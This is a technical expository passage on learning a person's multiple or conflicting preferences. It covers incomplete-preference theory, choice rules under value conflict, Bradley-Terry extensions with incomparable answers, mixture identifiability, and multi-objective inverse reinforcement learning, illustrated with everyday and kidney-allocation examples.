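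Lotteries provide information that choices between sure options do not. Suppose comfort alone and health alone are both admissible, so the walk is incomparable with the sofa and with the gym. A coin toss between the sofa and the gym averages 5 on both aims, so the walk, with 7 on both, is better. The walk stays better as long as the sofa's chance in the lottery is between 30% and 70%. A learner who found these two limits would know that the walk is 70% of the way from the worst option to the best on each aim, which the person's preferences among the three sure evenings would never reveal.

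Dubra and colleagues also proved that the preferences uniquely determine the collection of weighted sums that the set of utilities generates, up to added constants. Different sets can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of comfort and health to a set that contains both doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever comfort and health agree on a ranking, their average agrees too.

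The theorem therefore doesn't always recover a person's primitive utilities. If the person allows every weight from 0 to 1, comfort and health are at the two edges of the collection, and the theorem recovers both from the person's preferences, up to the choice of scale and zero point. If the person allows only comfort weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the edges are two blends of comfort and health. The theorem then recovers these blends, which mark the limits of the person's indecision, rather than comfort and health themselves.

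### Incomparable or equally good

A person who can't say whether the sofa or the gym is better might find them equally good. The small-improvement argument is a test for this. If the two were exactly equally good, a slight improvement to the sofa, such as a warm blanket, would make it better than the gym. So someone who prefers the sofa with the blanket to the sofa without it, but still can't rank the sofa with the blanket against the gym, did not find the original options equally good.

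The model with comfort weights from 0.4 to 0.6 gives this result. If the blanket raises the sofa's comfort from 10 to 11, the sofa is better than before at every allowed weight. But it still scores lower than the gym at a weight of 0.4 (4.4 to 6) and higher at 0.6 (6.6 to 4). The sofa's comfort would have to rise above 15 for it to beat the gym at every allowed weight.

A person who can't notice small differences in value can show the same pattern. Suppose their single utility function gives the sofa 0, the gym 0.9 and the sofa with a blanket 1.1, and they can't detect differences of 1 or less. They prefer the sofa with the blanket to the sofa without it, but they can't rank the gym against either. A larger improvement distinguishes this from conflict between utility functions. If the cause is a detection threshold, any improvement more than twice the threshold must make the person prefer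 the improved option. A person in conflict might need an improvement many times larger.

Ignorance is harder to rule out as the explanation. Someone who doesn't know how sore the gym will leave them may be unable to rank it against an evening on the sofa, with or without a blanket, even though one of the two would clearly suit them better. A trial session should settle the question for them, but it wouldn't help someone who knows exactly what both evenings are like and can't weigh comfort against health.

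An observer who sees only which options a person finds acceptable may mistake incomparability for a tie. Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, points out that accepting every option that no other option beats produces the same choices as picking the best options under a complete preference that treats unrankable pairs as ties. However, that complete preference may not be a normal ranking. Suppose a person prefers the sofa with a blanket to the sofa alone, but cannot rank either against the gym. Both sofa options would then tie with the gym, even though one is better than the other.

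### Levi's rule for choosing under conflict

Someone who can't rank the options still has to choose. Amartya Sen holds that they may choose any option as long as no other option is better. Levi's theory of unresolved conflict is stricter. A weighting is permissible if the person has not ruled it out, and they may choose an option only if it is the best on the whole menu under at least one permissible weighting. When outcomes are uncertain, the person may also be undecided between several sets of probabilities, and an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under some permissible pair of probabilities and utilities.

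If the person allows comfort weights from 0.2 to 0.8, all three options are admissible, because the gym has the highest utility at the lowest weights, the walk at middle weights and the sofa at the highest weights. If they allow only 0.4 to 0.6, only the walk is admissible, even though they still can't rank the sofa against the gym.

The two rules differ over poor compromises. Suppose every weight is permissible and the walk scores 4 on both aims. Sen's rule allows the walk, because neither the sofa nor the gym is better than it under every weighting. Levi's rule forbids it, because no weighting makes it the best of the three. But if the gym is closed, Levi's rule allows the walk, because it beats the sofa at comfort weights below 0.4. Levi's rule also allows the walk if only the sofa is unavailable.

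The poor walk is therefore acceptable when only one of the alternatives is available, but not when both are. No single preference relation, even an incomplete one, can produce this pattern, because an option that neither alternative beats would remain unbeaten when both were present. Stewart notes that Levi's rule generally has this feature.

The rule still requires that acceptable options stay acceptable when others are removed (property alpha), and that removing unacceptable options doesn't make a new one acceptable. Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski proved in 1981 that choices meet both conditions exactly when some set of complete rankings explains them, with the person accepting any option that is best under at least one ranking. The polite guest choosing cake violates the first condition, so unresolved conflict between fixed rankings of the slices can't explain the guest's behaviour.

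Stewart extends the result to people whose separate aims also leave some options unranked. Property alpha still holds, but a weaker condition replaces the other one. Under this weaker condition, an option that is the only acceptable choice on one menu and is also acceptable on a second must be acceptable when the menus are combined.

Levi's theory doesn't predict how often the person will choose each admissible option. Someone with three admissible evenings might go to the gym every time or rotate among all three. The switching model, by contrast, gives each aim a frequency. A learner that fits this model to a person in unresolved conflict will find frequencies, but they may come from habit or from whichever option the person thought of first.

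### Trading down to a loss

The classic objection to incomplete preferences is that they let a person accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose someone has planned an evening on the sofa with a blanket. A dealer offers them a gym pass in exchange, and since they can't rank the two, they accept. The dealer then offers an evening on the sofa without the blanket for the gym pass. They can't rank these either, so they accept again, and have now lost the blanket and gained nothing in return.

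This argument is weaker than the similar one against cyclic preferences. The shopper with the Christmas ornaments preferred each new box to the last, so their preferences led them to accept every trade in the cycle. Here, the person could have refused either trade without acting against any preference, so the argument shows only that their preferences permit the loss.

A rule against choosing any option worse than something already given up can remove this permission. After trading the sofa and blanket for the gym pass, the person turns down the plain sofa, because it is worse than the sofa with the blanket. To follow the rule, the person has to remember what they gave up, but they don't need to know what offers will come later. They also always have a permissible choice, because they can keep what they have. The rule let them accept it only because it was no worse than anything they had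 given up.

A person who knows the offers in advance can instead apply Levi's rule to whole plans. Keeping the sofa and blanket is better than ending up with the plain sofa under any weighting that gives comfort some weight, so the person may plan to keep the sofa and blanket or to end with the gym pass, but not to make both trades.

The drawback of the first rule is that past choices affect present ones. Two people with the same aims and the same gym pass can respond differently to the same offer because one of them once had a blanket. A critic can fairly ask why the lost blanket should matter now. A defender can answer that the person is choosing how a sequence of trades will end, and the earlier trades are part of that sequence. More practically, a preference learner that records only that the person kept the gym pass when offered the sofa will infer a preference for the gym that the person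 doesn't have.

### Evidence that people are undecided

Experiments suggest that indecision is common and follows a pattern. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that they also do so when the options are about equally attractive. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

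In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) looked for indecision in interviews that other researchers had conducted about who should receive a donated kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20 more. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

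Flanigan and Si recoded all 20 transcripts, each covering three such choices, partly by hand and partly with a language model. They looked for signs of indecision such as back-and-forth reasoning, hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs on at least two of their three choices. Because this evidence shows individuals struggling with single decisions, it bears more directly on conflict within a person than most evidence from pooled data. But hedging and self-correction can also come from uncertainty about the facts, so the 18 may include people whose values do not conflict.

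### Tallying the evidence on each side

Flanigan and Si's own model explains indecision by keeping the evidence for each option separate. A weighted sum immediately subtracts the disadvantages from the advantages, so a choice with strong arguments on both sides looks the same as one with hardly any arguments. Flanigan and Si illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley. A person is indifferent about whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers.

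For options x and y, the model computes two totals:

evidence for x = sum of wᵢ × (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) over the aims that favour x

evidence for y = sum of wᵢ × (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) over the aims that favour y

If the two totals add up to less than a first threshold, the person is indifferent. Otherwise, the person has a preference if the difference between the totals is at least a certain fraction of their sum, called the decisiveness threshold τ. If the difference is smaller, the person is in conflict.

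The table shows the model applied to the evening example, with comfort and health weighted equally, scores divided by 10, and an indifference threshold below 0.2.

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference as a share of the sum | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa or gym | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Conflict | Conflict |
| Walk or sofa | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4 | Walk | Conflict |
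| Walk or walk in the rain | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | Walk | Walk |

The walk is 7 points healthier than the sofa and 3 points less comfortable, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the walk and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the sofa. A person with a threshold of 0.3 finds this decisive, but a person with a threshold of 0.5 does not.

With two equally weighted aims, a decisiveness threshold of τ gives the same preferences as unanimity over admissible comfort weights from (1 − τ)/2 to (1 + τ)/2. A threshold of 0.3 corresponds to weights from 0.35 to 0.65, and the walk beats the sofa at all of them. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to weights from 0.25 to 0.75, and at 0.75 the sofa wins by 7.5 to 7.

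The unanimity model has no equivalent of the indifference threshold, which can produce an odd result. The ordinary walk is better than the walk in the rain on both aims, but with a threshold of 0.25, which Flanigan and Si use in some of their simulations, the person would be indifferent between them because the total evidence is only 0.2.

When both thresholds are zero, the person always has a preference, and with suitable noise the model becomes Bradley-Terry. Flanigan and Si prove that this special case also requires that how well a decision serves each aim does not depend on the other decisions. Some aims, such as treating people equally, concern a whole pattern of decisions, and choices between single options may not reveal them at all.

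### Forced answers and reported indecision

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when an undecided person has to answer anyway. They created 40 artificial people, each with random weights on five features of patients. The learner chose informative pairs of patients to ask about and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. Both thresholds were 0.25. When undecided, some of the artificial people tossed a coin, some followed their most important decisive feature, and some chose the patient most like themselves.

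All three rules distorted the estimated weights, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When people followed their most important feature, the learner overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of the 40 runs. The table shows how far the learner's recommendations fell short of the best available choices, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices.

| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
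|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because moderately wrong weights usually lead to the same choice as the right ones. The worst-case losses matter more for a rule that allocates kidneys. Both columns measure loss by the person's weighted total, although Flanigan and Si don't claim that an undecided person prefers the option with the highest total.

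In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided, and the learner used these reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, its total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.34 for a learner that discarded undecided answers and 0.16 for one that received forced answers, even though the forced answers followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. After 25 questions, the average loss from the recommendations was 0.03% with reported indecision, 1.2% with forced answers and 1.8% with undecided answers discarded.

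Reports of indecision are useful because they set both a lower and an upper limit on the weights. If someone with a decisiveness threshold of 0.3 reports a conflict between the sofa and the gym, their weight on comfort must be between 0.35 and 0.65. A forced choice of the gym suggests only that the weight is below 0.5. The results were almost the same whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or gave one answer for both. The learner also did nearly as well when it estimated the thresholds itself. The perfect forced answers gave better results only when indecision was most widespread.

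The size of this advantage depends on people reporting honestly and accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they are undecided to save effort. Their simulated people were also unrealistically precise, because noise affected the boundary between preference and conflict but not the point at which they became indifferent.

### A fourth answer for Bradley-Terry

Drago and colleagues add incomparability to the Bradley-Terry model. They work in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by maximising a reward. A human expert compares two recorded courses of action and can say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues treat this last answer as evidence that the expert's aims conflict, whereas many systems discard it as a failure to respond.

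Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead over the second on two aims. Each answer gets a score:

first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The numbers α and β represent the person's general tendency to call options equal or incomparable, and γ measures their sensitivity to conflict. With more than two aims, the incomparability score uses the standard deviation of the leads, which measures how much they differ. With one aim and no incomparable or equal answers, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry.

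The table gives the probabilities for the original comfort and health scores, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa or gym | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Walk or sofa | 17% | 0.3% | 6% | 77% |
| Walk or walk in the rain | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |

When γ is lowered to 0.2, the chance that the person prefers the walk to the sofa rises to 51%, and the chance that they answer "incomparable" falls to 29%. Sensitivity to conflict therefore has much the same effect as Flanigan and Si's decisiveness threshold.

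The incomparability score can be too high because it rises with any difference between the leads, even when no aim favours the second option. Suppose the first option is 7 points more comfortable and equally healthy. It is the better option, but if γ is 0.8, "incomparable" scores about 4.0 and "first is better" only 3.5. With two aims, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this error. With four or more aims, no value of γ both prevents it and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer in every case of extreme conflict.

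### Why the likelihood cannot be convex

A learner fits the model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed answers. In ordinary Bradley-Terry, this loss is a convex function of the difference in utility, so a search that keeps reducing it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Drago and colleagues proved that the loss can't be convex for a model that includes the fourth answer, has two or more aims and meets some basic requirements.

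An answer of "incomparable" does not show which aim favours which option. If a person gives this answer for the sofa and the gym, the sofa may be more comfortable and the gym healthier, or the other way round, and both explanations fit equally well. Halfway between these explanations, the options are equal on both aims, so the person should have answered "equally good" instead. The loss is therefore not convex, because it is low at both explanations and higher between them.

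The full proof rules out every model that makes "equally good" the likeliest answer when there is no difference on any aim, and "incomparable" the likeliest when large differences point in opposite directions. Consider pairs in which one aim gains x and the other loses x, and let x run from very negative to very positive. Suppose the loss for each answer were convex along this line. A convex curve that levels off at both ends has to be flat, and one that levels off at one end can't rise towards that end. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

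1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off. Its loss must be flat, which means that its probability has the same value p everywhere. In the middle, "equally good" is likelier still, so p is below 1/2.
2. The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, it would have to be at least as high there as in the middle, where it exceeds p. But "incomparable" is the likeliest answer at the ends.
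3. The two preference answers therefore share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each is less likely than p, so each must have a probability above 1 − 2p, which is more than zero. Their losses level off at both ends and must also be flat.
4. The other three answers now have constant probabilities that add up to 1. This leaves nothing for "equally good" in the middle, where it should be the likeliest answer.

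A downhill search may settle on a set of utilities that is not the best fit. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. They also give a procedure that finds the best fit for two aims by dividing the problem into a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient procedure for three aims is an open problem.

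Even the best fit leaves some of the utilities undetermined. If the comparisons are varied enough, the model recovers the sum of the aims' utilities, up to a constant. With two aims, it also recovers how they differ, but not the size of the conflict between them or which aim is which. With three or more aims, infinitely many sets of separate utilities can predict the same answers.

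## Estimating the separate utilities from choices

Estimation is easiest when each answer is labelled with the aim it reflects. For example, a person says which of two evenings is more comfortable and, separately, which is healthier. The learner then fits one Bradley-Terry model to the comfort answers and another to the health answers.

### When the answers have labels

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the task into two stages. First, experts compare options on one named value at a time, such as the sustainability of two driving routes, and a neural network learns a score for each value. The method then estimates from one agent's behaviour how much weight that agent gives each value. People can agree about which route burns less fuel even if they disagree about how much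 fuel matters, so the scores can be learned from other people's answers, and only the weights have to be estimated from the person's own behaviour. Using other people's answers works better for health than for comfort, because people differ in what they find comfortable.

A weighted sum depends on the sizes of the scores, so the experts also report how strongly one option beats the other, as a number y between 0 and 1. The learner treats y as a Bradley-Terry probability and solves for the difference:

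score(a) − score(b) = ln(y / (1 − y))

If the sofa beats the walk on comfort with y = 0.95, the sofa's comfort score is about 3 points higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that exact answers of this kind recover each score up to an added constant if a chain of comparisons connects all the options. The constants don't affect how any weighted sum ranks the options.

Nobody could answer precisely enough to distinguish large differences. A lead of 7 points corresponds to y = 0.9991 and a lead of 10 points to y = 0.99995. The paper suggests that people could instead rate the options on a fixed scale, and the learner could convert the ratings.

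The weights also have no meaning apart from the units of the scores. In the paper's example, the city route scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel prefers the highway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city. Halving the unit of time doubles the time scores, and the city route then scores higher with the same weights.

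Training labels have to cover both sides of a conflict between preferences. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on dilemmas with answers for two opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them. After training on only one side, one small model chose the right answer for that side 85% of the time, but its accuracy on the opposite side fell from 64% to 35%. When trained on both sides of each dilemma together, it reached 88% on the first side and 82% on the opposite side.

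### Guessing the missing labels

Most recorded choices have no label showing which utility function guided them. The standard way to fit the switching model without these labels is expectation-maximisation, which estimates the labels, updates the model to match, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the learner already knows that the person picks the sofa over the gym with probability 0.9 in a comfort mood and 0.1 in a health mood. Over ten evenings, the person picks the sofa six times. The learner wants to know s, the share of evenings with a comfort mood, and starts with a guess of 0.5. Each round has two steps:

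1. For each evening, calculate the chance that the person was in a comfort mood. By Bayes' rule, this is 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)) if they picked the sofa and 0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9(1 − s)) if they picked the gym.
2. Average these chances over the ten evenings. The average is the new value of s.

| Round | Share at the start | Chance of comfort, sofa evening | Chance of comfort, gym evening | New share |
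|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Final | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.625 |

The estimate settles at 0.625 because the model then predicts exactly what the learner observed: 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. Ten evenings are very little data, so one more sofa evening in place of a gym evening would have moved the estimate to 0.75.

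A learner usually has to estimate the utilities as well. In the second step, it refits each mood's utilities, weighting each evening by the probability that it belonged to that mood. With the ten evenings and the same starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the learner stops after one round with a comfort share of 0.58. If it starts with a share of 0.3, it stops at 0.49. Both answers predict six sofas in ten, and so do infinitely many others, because one frequency can't determine a share and two probabilities.

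Even with richer data, expectation-maximisation can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Running it from several starting points is a simple precaution.

### Two moods or one noisy utility

A single noisy utility explains the ten evenings as well as two moods do. If the sofa's utility is about 0.41 higher than the gym's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the sofa on 60% of evenings and gives the recorded choices exactly the same probability. Recording more evenings of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

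Asking two questions on the same evening does help. Suppose the learner also asks whether the person wants a pie or a salad for dinner, and each mood favours its own option with the same probability as before. The person's mood affects both answers, whereas independent noise affects each answer separately.

| Answers on one evening | Switching between moods | One utility with independent noise |
|---|---|---|
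| Both favour comfort | 51% | 36% |
| Both favour health | 31% | 16% |
| One of each | 18% | 48% |

The values in the first row are 0.625 × 0.9² + 0.375 × 0.1² = 0.51 for switching and 0.6² = 0.36 for noise. Over 20 evenings, a person with two moods should give about four split answers and a noisy chooser about ten, which would usually be enough for the learner to tell them apart.

The two questions need to differ in everything except the aims involved. If both were about exercise, rain could push both answers towards comfort without any change of mood. Even if one is about exercise and the other about dinner, a long day at work might affect both answers, so matching answers show that the choices share an influence but not that the influence is an aim. Someone who goes to the gym so that they can eat pie later would choose health in one answer and comfort in the other, even though they care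 about both.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that several existing methods depend on groups of answers from the same source. One method, by Oh and Shah, needs several comparisons from the same type of user even with unlimited data. For a single person, the equivalent is several answers given in the same mood. A complete ranking of the options made on one evening would also work, because every comparison in it reflects that evening's mood.

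### What unlimited data would determine

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose a person switches between rankings without any noise, and the learner knows how often they choose each option from every menu. With three options, this information determines how often the person uses each of the six possible rankings. For example, the walk beats the sofa but loses to the gym only in the ranking gym, walk, sofa, so

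P(gym, walk, sofa) = P(walk over sofa) − P(walk from all three)

For the person who follows comfort on 60% of evenings and health on 40%, this gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, the share of health evenings.

The calculation stops working with four options. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice frequencies generally don't determine a unique distribution of preferences. The table gives an example with two people, who each use one ranking on half of evenings and another on the rest.

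| Person | Half of evenings | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | Sofa, bath, run, gym | Bath, sofa, gym, run |
| Dan | Sofa, bath, gym, run | Bath, sofa, run, gym |

Carla and Dan choose with the same frequencies from every menu. Both always prefer resting to exercising, and both divide their choices evenly between the sofa and the bath, and between the run and the gym. But Carla prefers the run on evenings when she prefers the sofa, while Dan prefers it on evenings when he prefers the bath. A learner could tell them apart by asking each of them to choose between sofa and bath, and between run and gym, on the same evening. More generally, *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that joint choices from a small number of menus are enough to identify the preferences if the modeller suitably restricts which preferences are possible.

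Such restrictions can also make the answer unique without joint choices. One is single-crossing, which means that the possible rankings can be put in a fixed order along which the preference between any two options changes at most once. This holds for someone who always maximises a weighted sum of comfort and health but whose weight on comfort varies from evening to evening, because each pair of options can change places at most once as that weight rises. For choices among lotteries, another restriction is that every preference in the distribution follows expected utility theory. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the distribution is then unique. *Random Non-Expected Utility* shows that uniqueness can fail when people depart from that theory.

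### Mixtures with noise

If the person also makes random slips within each mood, the switching model becomes a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(a over b) = s × P(a over b in a comfort mood) + (1 − s) × P(a over b in a health mood)

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". It was an open question whether pairwise choices could identify even two components until Zhang and colleagues proved that such choices almost always can when there are five or more options.

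Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns suggests why five options matter. With n options, each mood has n − 1 utilities to estimate, because only differences between utilities matter, and the share s adds one more unknown. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options gives one equation.

| Options | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

Even with enough equations, there may be several solutions, because the equations are polynomial. Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove that the number of solutions is the same for nearly all values of the parameters, so they only had to solve one well-behaved case by computer and confirm that its solution was unique. If people choose from menus of three instead of pairs, or rank whole lists, four options are enough.

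The solution is unique only up to swapping the two components, because nothing in the choices shows which one is comfort. Uniqueness can also fail in other ways. For example, if the two moods are equally common and their utilities are exact opposites, the person picks each option in every pair half the time, however strong the preferences are. Such exceptions have measure zero, but if a person's aims are nearly opposed and nearly balanced, a learner might still need an enormous number of choices to separate the moods.

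The theorem is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, because the two results make different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two components with Bradley-Terry noise in each, so a learner can infer the size of a mood's preferences from how often the person slips in that mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues allow people to choose perfectly within each context, which leaves no slips to measure. A learner that applies the theorem to a real person therefore assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes that person's slips accurately.

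### Separating motives that act together

In a weighted-sum model, every choice reflects all the aims at once, so the learner needs menus on which the aims vary separately. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied this with a simple game. A chooser picks one of two ways to pay themselves and another player, who has no say. One of the utility functions the researchers describe is

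utility = A × own^γ + B × other^γ − C × behind^γ − D × ahead^γ

Here "own" and "other" are the chooser's and the other player's payoffs. "Behind" is how much less the chooser gets than the other player, "ahead" is how much more, and each is zero when it does not apply. The weights A to D measure self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and γ describes how sensitivity changes with the size of the amounts.

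Many earlier experiments asked people to divide a fixed sum, which can't separate generosity from a dislike of being ahead. Suppose γ is 1 and someone holds more than half of ten coins. Until the split is even, each coin they give the other player lowers their own payoff by 1, raises the other player's by 1 and shrinks the gap by 2. Because these effects always occur in the same proportion, either motive could explain the choice.

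Stanley and colleagues instead drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Some of these separate the motives clearly. For example, if the chooser gets 3 either way and the other player gets either 3 or 5, an altruistic chooser would pick 5 and an envious one would pick 3. They compared 526 candidate utility functions, with a penalty for complexity, and selected one with seven parameters. Under this function, most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the usual finding.

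These are estimates for individuals, so they bear directly on modelling one person. They also show the effect of leaving an aim out of the model. If the utility function has no term for altruism, concern for the other player appears as a dislike of inequality. The estimate may be stable and still describe the wrong motive. In the evening example, a learner can't separate comfort from health if every gain in comfort comes with the same loss of health, so it would need to offer some evenings that are both comfortable and healthy and some that are neither.

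### Aims that leave no trace in single choices

Some aims concern a whole pattern of decisions, and Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single decisions can miss them completely. Their example has two recipients and two equally valuable goods. Suppose one recipient is the person's relative and the other is a stranger. The equality score is 1 if each recipient gets one good and 0 if either gets both.

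The learner asks who should get the first good without saying who will get the second, so the person has to consider both cases. Giving the first good to the relative scores 1 point higher on equality than giving it to the stranger if the second goes to the stranger, and 1 point lower if the second goes to the relative. Whether the person averages the two cases or looks only at the largest possible gain, the two options score the same on equality, so their answer depends only on their other aims.

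Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Apart from noise, they answer in favour of the relative for both goods. A learner that evaluates each decision separately can fit these answers perfectly by treating family as the person's only aim, and it recommends giving both goods to the relative. By the person's own weights, that scores 0.1, while giving one good to each scores 0.95 and giving both to the stranger scores 0.

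A more sophisticated learner can't solve the problem with the same questions. Flanigan and Si prove that if the learner doesn't know in advance how noisy the person's answers are, those answers are compatible with any weight on equality of at least 0 and less than 1. The proof applies to aims that favour each answer equally strongly in equally many situations, which Flanigan and Si call "perfectly inseparable".

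A learner can also misread choices that come from other aims of this kind. Suppose the person wants the first recipient to get 60% of the goods and the second 40%, and scores each outcome as minus the sum of the squared differences from these shares. Giving one good to each scores −0.02, giving both to the first recipient scores −0.32 and giving both to the second scores −0.72.

When the learner asks about one good, giving it to the first recipient gains 0.70 if the other good goes to the second, while giving it to the second gains only 0.30 if the other good goes to the first. Giving it to the first recipient gains more on average, so the person names the first recipient both times. A learner that treats the decisions as separate concludes that the first recipient should get everything, although the person wants nearly equal shares.

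Someone who wants a balanced week has an aim like this, because the value of tonight's gym session depends on the other evenings. A person might remember that they went to the gym yesterday and answer accordingly, but the proof excludes this by assuming that the person treats every pattern of other decisions alike. A learner could use such memories by recording what happened on earlier evenings, or it could ask about complete weeks. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to describe their aims and then using those descriptions to interpret their choices, but they leave the details to future work.

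### Learning from sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate rewards from sequences of actions, such as the roads a driver takes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with a parallel tradition in economics and finds that in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of route recommendations by 16% to 24%. The function describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Because it pools trips from so many people, it can't show whether a particular driver has several aims or switches between them.

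Modular inverse reinforcement learning gives each aim its own reward and estimates how strongly each one influences the person's actions. The second stage of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method is similar. It starts with a guess at the weights on the separate rewards, computes how a noisy reward-maximiser with those weights would act, and compares this with the observed behaviour. If the simulated agent takes an action more often than was observed, the method adjusts the weights to make that action less attractive, then repeats the comparison.

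The researchers designed two simulated tests. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which includes avoiding reckless risks, against saving as many people as possible, whatever the consequences. The simulation has 1,200 possible states, and each plan has 50 actions. The other test uses a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, where drivers care about fuel, comfort and time. These values are correlated, which makes their weights harder to estimate. All the simulated agents maximise a weighted sum, so the tests can show whether the method recovers the weights when its assumptions hold, but not whether people choose this way.

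Behaviour also gives little evidence of how a person ranks the options they never choose. If someone always chooses *a* when *b* and *c* are available, any reward function that ranks *a* first fits their behaviour, however it ranks *b* and *c*. This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the separate scores from comparisons and use behaviour only to estimate the weights.

Multiple-intention inverse reinforcement learning applies the switching model to sequences. It assumes that each recorded sequence, such as a drive across town, has one intention, and uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the intentions and their rewards together. Under this assumption, the many decisions in a single drive provide the same kind of evidence as several questions on one evening. The assumption fails for someone like Alice, who sets out for the vegetarian café but gives in to the donut shop on the way.

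Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, reduce the risk of a poor solution by grouping the sequences by their observable features and starting expectation-maximisation from those groups. They prove that this starting point is close to the best solution if the kinds of behaviour are distinct enough. They also used the method to find distinct driving styles in a large collection of GPS records. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles an unknown number of intentions. At each round, its procedure can assign a sequence to an existing intention or create a new one, and it deletes any intention left without sequences.

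### Inferring an order of priority

Other methods estimate aims that the person considers in order of importance. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, add noise to the lexicographic rule with thresholds. The chance that x clearly beats y on aim i is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

where r is the reward, ε is the threshold and α determines how consistently the person applies it. The person chooses by the first aim with a clear winner. Suppose health comes first, with a threshold of 8 and α equal to 1. The walk's 7-point lead over the sofa is then decisive only 27% of the time, while the gym's 10-point lead is decisive 88% of the time. The method estimates the rewards, their order and the thresholds together by finding the values that make the observed comparisons most probable.

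In a simulation of cancer treatment, the clinicians' first aim was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or above, and their second was to shrink the tumour. Two models were fitted to the same 1,000 comparisons between 1,000 simulated courses of treatment, then tested on 1,000 new comparisons. The model with two ordered rewards predicted 92.4% of the new comparisons correctly, compared with 89.1% for the model with a single reward. This advantage of 3.3 percentage points was only slightly larger than the variation between the five runs, which was about 2.7 points for the two-reward model.

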